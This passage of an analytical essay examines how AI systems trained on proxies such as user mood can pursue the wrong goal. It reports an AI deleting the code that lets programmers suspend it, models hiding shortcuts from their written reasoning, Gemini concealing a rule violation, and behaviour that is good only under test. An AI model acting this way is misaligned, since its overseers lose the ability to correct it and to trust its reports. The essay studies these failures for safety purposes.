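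Other commenters doubted that the distinction was deep. One argued that both AIs have a wrong goal that matched the right one in training, and that one clean goal differs from many small ones only in degree. Another, who apparently worked on the CoinRun experiment, divided the cases by whether the reward was correct. If the drugged prisoners still earn the AI its reward, the developers specified the reward badly, whereas CoinRun's agent had a correct reward and learned the wrong goal anyway. This division is more useful to a company choosing a measure, because a better questionnaire can improve a bad reward but may not help if the AI learned something else from a good one.

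Nobody knows which failure is more likely in practice. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for why training makes some traits more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. An AI that seeks reward would be closer to having a single goal than a mixture, but that goal would be reward, and happiness would be a means to it.

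### What has to be true

The argument combines four claims:

1. A weak AI can raise its proxy only in ways that also serve the intended target.
2. A stronger AI gains options, such as directly altering people's feelings, preferences or answers, that raise the proxy and harm the target.
3. Developers test only what the weaker AI can do.
4. An AI that recognizes a test may behave as its developers want for as long as the test lasts.

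Bostrom's story about the sponsor depends only on the first three. The fourth would make matters worse by keeping the danger hidden even after the AI had thought of the electrodes.

### Early signs, and what fixing them achieves

Taken literally, the claim that the difference stays hidden while AI is weak is already false. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 pleased users by flattering them, and the model was not superintelligent. Choosing for pleasant feelings and choosing for purpose lead to different decisions about ordinary things like jobs, and people already ask chatbots for advice on these, so a developer can look for the differences now.

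Yudkowsky could accept all this, since his fable also has an early sign, the tickling. The programmers notice and fix the tickling, but the AI's goal is still to produce smiles. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds machines that build more machines, and these flood the workplace instead. Ruling out one extreme solution leaves the next-best one, which is probably extreme too. Arbital says early mistakes of this kind may look harmless and easy to patch, leading people who rely on testing to believe they have solved the problem.

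OpenAI's experience partly supports this. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, yet at first it did poorly on the new test of emotional reliance. Reducing sycophancy had evidently not fixed a closely related way of pleasing users against their interests. But OpenAI found the second problem as soon as it tested for it, and the model soon did far better. This is good evidence that corrections can be narrow, but much weaker evidence that the problems they miss will stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

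Developers could test how narrow a correction is by leaving some kinds of failure out of the training and checking whether those improve too. For example, they could train a chatbot to stop flattering people about their business plans, then see whether it also becomes more honest about their poems and stops prolonging late-night conversations. If it does, the training has probably changed something general. If only the business advice improves, the training has fixed just the failure it targeted.

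Repeated corrections also make a good test result less informative. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this point about an Anthropic model. Apollo Research had examined an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic kept training the model until it seemed aligned, then released it without another examination by Apollo. Anthropic believed that this version would have done better, and it may well have been right. But suppose a test catches a flawed model 80 percent of the time, and a company retrains and retests up to ten times without ever removing the flaw. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The company could guard against this by saving a separate set of tests for the version it intends to release and using them only once.

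### Releasing slowly and stopping in time

Danaher once raised the obvious objection to the whole argument, which is that developers can test an AI rigorously in a restricted environment before they release it, and so should be able to ensure that it is friendly. Car makers work in roughly this way. *AI safety seems hard to measure* describes the hope that AI developers could do this too, trying another method whenever a test goes badly, but warns that AI systems may look safer than they are.

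Arbital answers with an analogy from statistics. Someone who draws balls at random from a barrel can estimate what the next ball from that barrel will be. That estimate isn't guaranteed to apply to a different barrel, though it may still be informative if the barrels are alike. A stronger AI with more options is like a different barrel. Arbital also lists more mundane problems. The company in the lead may be the least careful. Or a company may find that no AI passes the tests it first had in mind, and lower its standards after enough frustration.

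Developers usually release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and they can test each one before giving it to everyone. This answer would be decisive only if they went from a weak AI to an all-powerful one in a single step. The options available to successive models should be fairly similar. However, in the experiments with simulated traffic, a modestly larger network switched abruptly to a harmful strategy. New tools can also give an AI new options. A chatbot that could previously only talk to the father might gain access to his calendar, his bank account or the device that delivers his medication. But developers know when they are adding such a tool, so they can test the chatbot with it first.

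Developers can also test how an AI would treat options it doesn't have yet by describing them. For example, they can ask a chatbot that can't give anyone a drug whether it would recommend a lifetime of bliss in a tank. This weakens the claim that developers test only what the current system can do. But developers have to imagine the option first, which Danaher's filters make difficult, and an AI's answer about an imaginary case may not match what it would do in a real one.

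Some of the feared options, such as persuading people to expect less from life, already exist in mild forms. This makes the second claim more plausible and the third less plausible, because a company can study such effects on current users.

Neth considers a strategy he calls "chill optimization". Developers build the best proxy they can and start optimizing it. They only need to know whether people's lives are getting better or worse overall, not how good they are. If lives are getting worse, the developers stop, look for a better proxy and start again. The strategy stops a decline from continuing, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best outcome, or even to improve on the present, because things might get worse from the start.

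Stopping once T stops rising works well in the earlier example of a person who starts with 2 points each of pleasant feelings and purpose. As the system raises pleasant feelings, T goes from 4 to a peak of 6, not far below the best possible 6.64, and a developer who stops there keeps the whole gain. But suppose each update of the chatbot raises pleasant feelings by 0.05, and the developer learns how an update affected T only after releasing three more. By the time the first harmful update shows up in the data, pleasant feelings are at 4.20, purpose is down to 0.70 and T is 4.90, so more than half of the gain is gone. If the developer had learned of the harm after releasing only one more update, T would have been 5.61.

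People also need to know why things are getting worse. As Neth points out, the optimization could be helping while a natural disaster or somebody else's hostile actions do greater harm. A company whose users report less purpose during a recession could withdraw a chatbot that was making the recession easier to bear. It could also blame the recession for harm that its chatbot had caused. Keeping a random group of users on the old version would help to separate the chatbot's effects from the recession's.

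The AI must also let its developers stop it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without trouble in about a day. A more capable system might recognize that it can't raise its proxy after being switched off. In one of Arbital's examples, programmers install code that detects certain bad thoughts, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works perfectly throughout development. Then a more advanced version of the AI realizes that the code can only get in the way of its current goals, and deletes the code.

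Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that making AI systems accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every situation. This seems right, because developers can say what a successful shutdown looks like but have no comparable description of a good life.

### Whether an AI that understands happiness would pursue it

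Making smiley faces the size of molecules seems like a mistake that only a stupid machine would make. Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training AI to value human smiles, argued in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* that an AI better than humans at recognizing expressions would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiles. Today's language models make this objection more compelling, because they can explain at length why locking people up with a supply of opiates isn't what anyone means by making them happy.

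Soares agrees that a powerful AI would understand this. He worries that people will therefore treat the whole problem as a lack of skill that smarter models will overcome. An AI can answer questions using an accurate concept of happiness and act on a different one, because the developers trained the two separately. In Yudkowsky's fable, understanding makes things worse, because the AI knows what the programmers would think of heroin and so conceals its plan.

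The same gap is common in people. A casino owner, for example, may understand a gambler's interests very well without serving them. In a 2026 study of misbehaving models, Anthropic similarly distinguishes a model that misses a harm from one that recognizes the problem and acts anyway, since the two need different safeguards. The study examines what the model seems to have believed and what else it could have done. Anthropic interprets the model's written reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect how the model made its decision.

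But the model's understanding could still help a great deal. A developer who wants a chatbot to promote purpose doesn't have to teach it the concept through smiles or survey scores, because the model has already learned it from human writing. Training then has to connect that concept to the model's behavior. In the experiment with the cheese preferences, models that had read different explanations of the same preferences generalized differently, which suggests that developers can influence this connection. But it might not hold under strong optimization for a mood score. If flattery reliably earns more reward than helping someone find purpose, training will favor flattery, however well the model understands the difference.

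### Good behavior that depends on being tested

Yudkowsky uses an example to show why good behavior may be worthless as evidence. Someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that a con man could use to steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you repeatedly ask this person for five-dollar bills, and they hand over every one. Both an honest person and a con man would do this, so even a thousand bills wouldn't help you tell which one you're dealing with.

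Danaher found this conclusion alarming because it seems to mean that no evidence could show an AI to be safe. He compared it to the view that any evil, including smallpox, might serve the hidden purposes of a benevolent God. Yudkowsky replied that a con man's reason for seeming honest is far more straightforward than any reason a good God might have for smallpox. He also argued that evidence is possible, but that it has to come from something other than the short-term results of the AI's behavior, such as a record of its thoughts that would capture its first intention to hide them.

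Language models offer something like such a record, since many write out their reasoning before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how easily this record can lose its value. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, even though signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If this share and the 26 percent increase cover the same shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model continued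 to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

Training made the model less likely to write the words that lowered its reward, but the shortcuts continued. The model didn't need a plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. Something similar could happen if a company saw its chatbot write "this will keep the user talking" and penalized the sentence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who follows this policy keeps a useful source of evidence, although a model may still leave things out for other reasons.

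Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave well. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that Gemini 3 broke a rule in 80 percent of runs of one task, and that in some of those runs it noted that it might be in a test and broke the rule anyway. This counts against the idea that current models consistently behave better when they think they are being tested. But the model also concealed the violation in its final answer, so a user who read only that answer would have thought it had complied.

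The AI in Yudkowsky's fable also has a reason to wait that a chatbot may lack. It wants as many smiles as possible over the long run, so it refrains from giving people heroin. A chatbot trained to improve each user's mood by the end of a conversation gains nothing in that conversation by holding back for the sake of later ones. It would have a reason to wait only if it had learned a longer-term goal, which training on long projects or on users' later well-being might encourage.

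A simpler kind of test-dependent behavior doesn't require such a goal. If developers correct a chatbot mostly in conversations that look like tests, it may learn to behave well only in those. Developers could check for this by running the same separating case in two forms, one obviously artificial and one that closely imitates a real user's chat history. If the user mentions an early shift in both, and the chatbot says good night in the artificial version but asks another question in the realistic one, it has behaved well only where it could tell that someone was checking.
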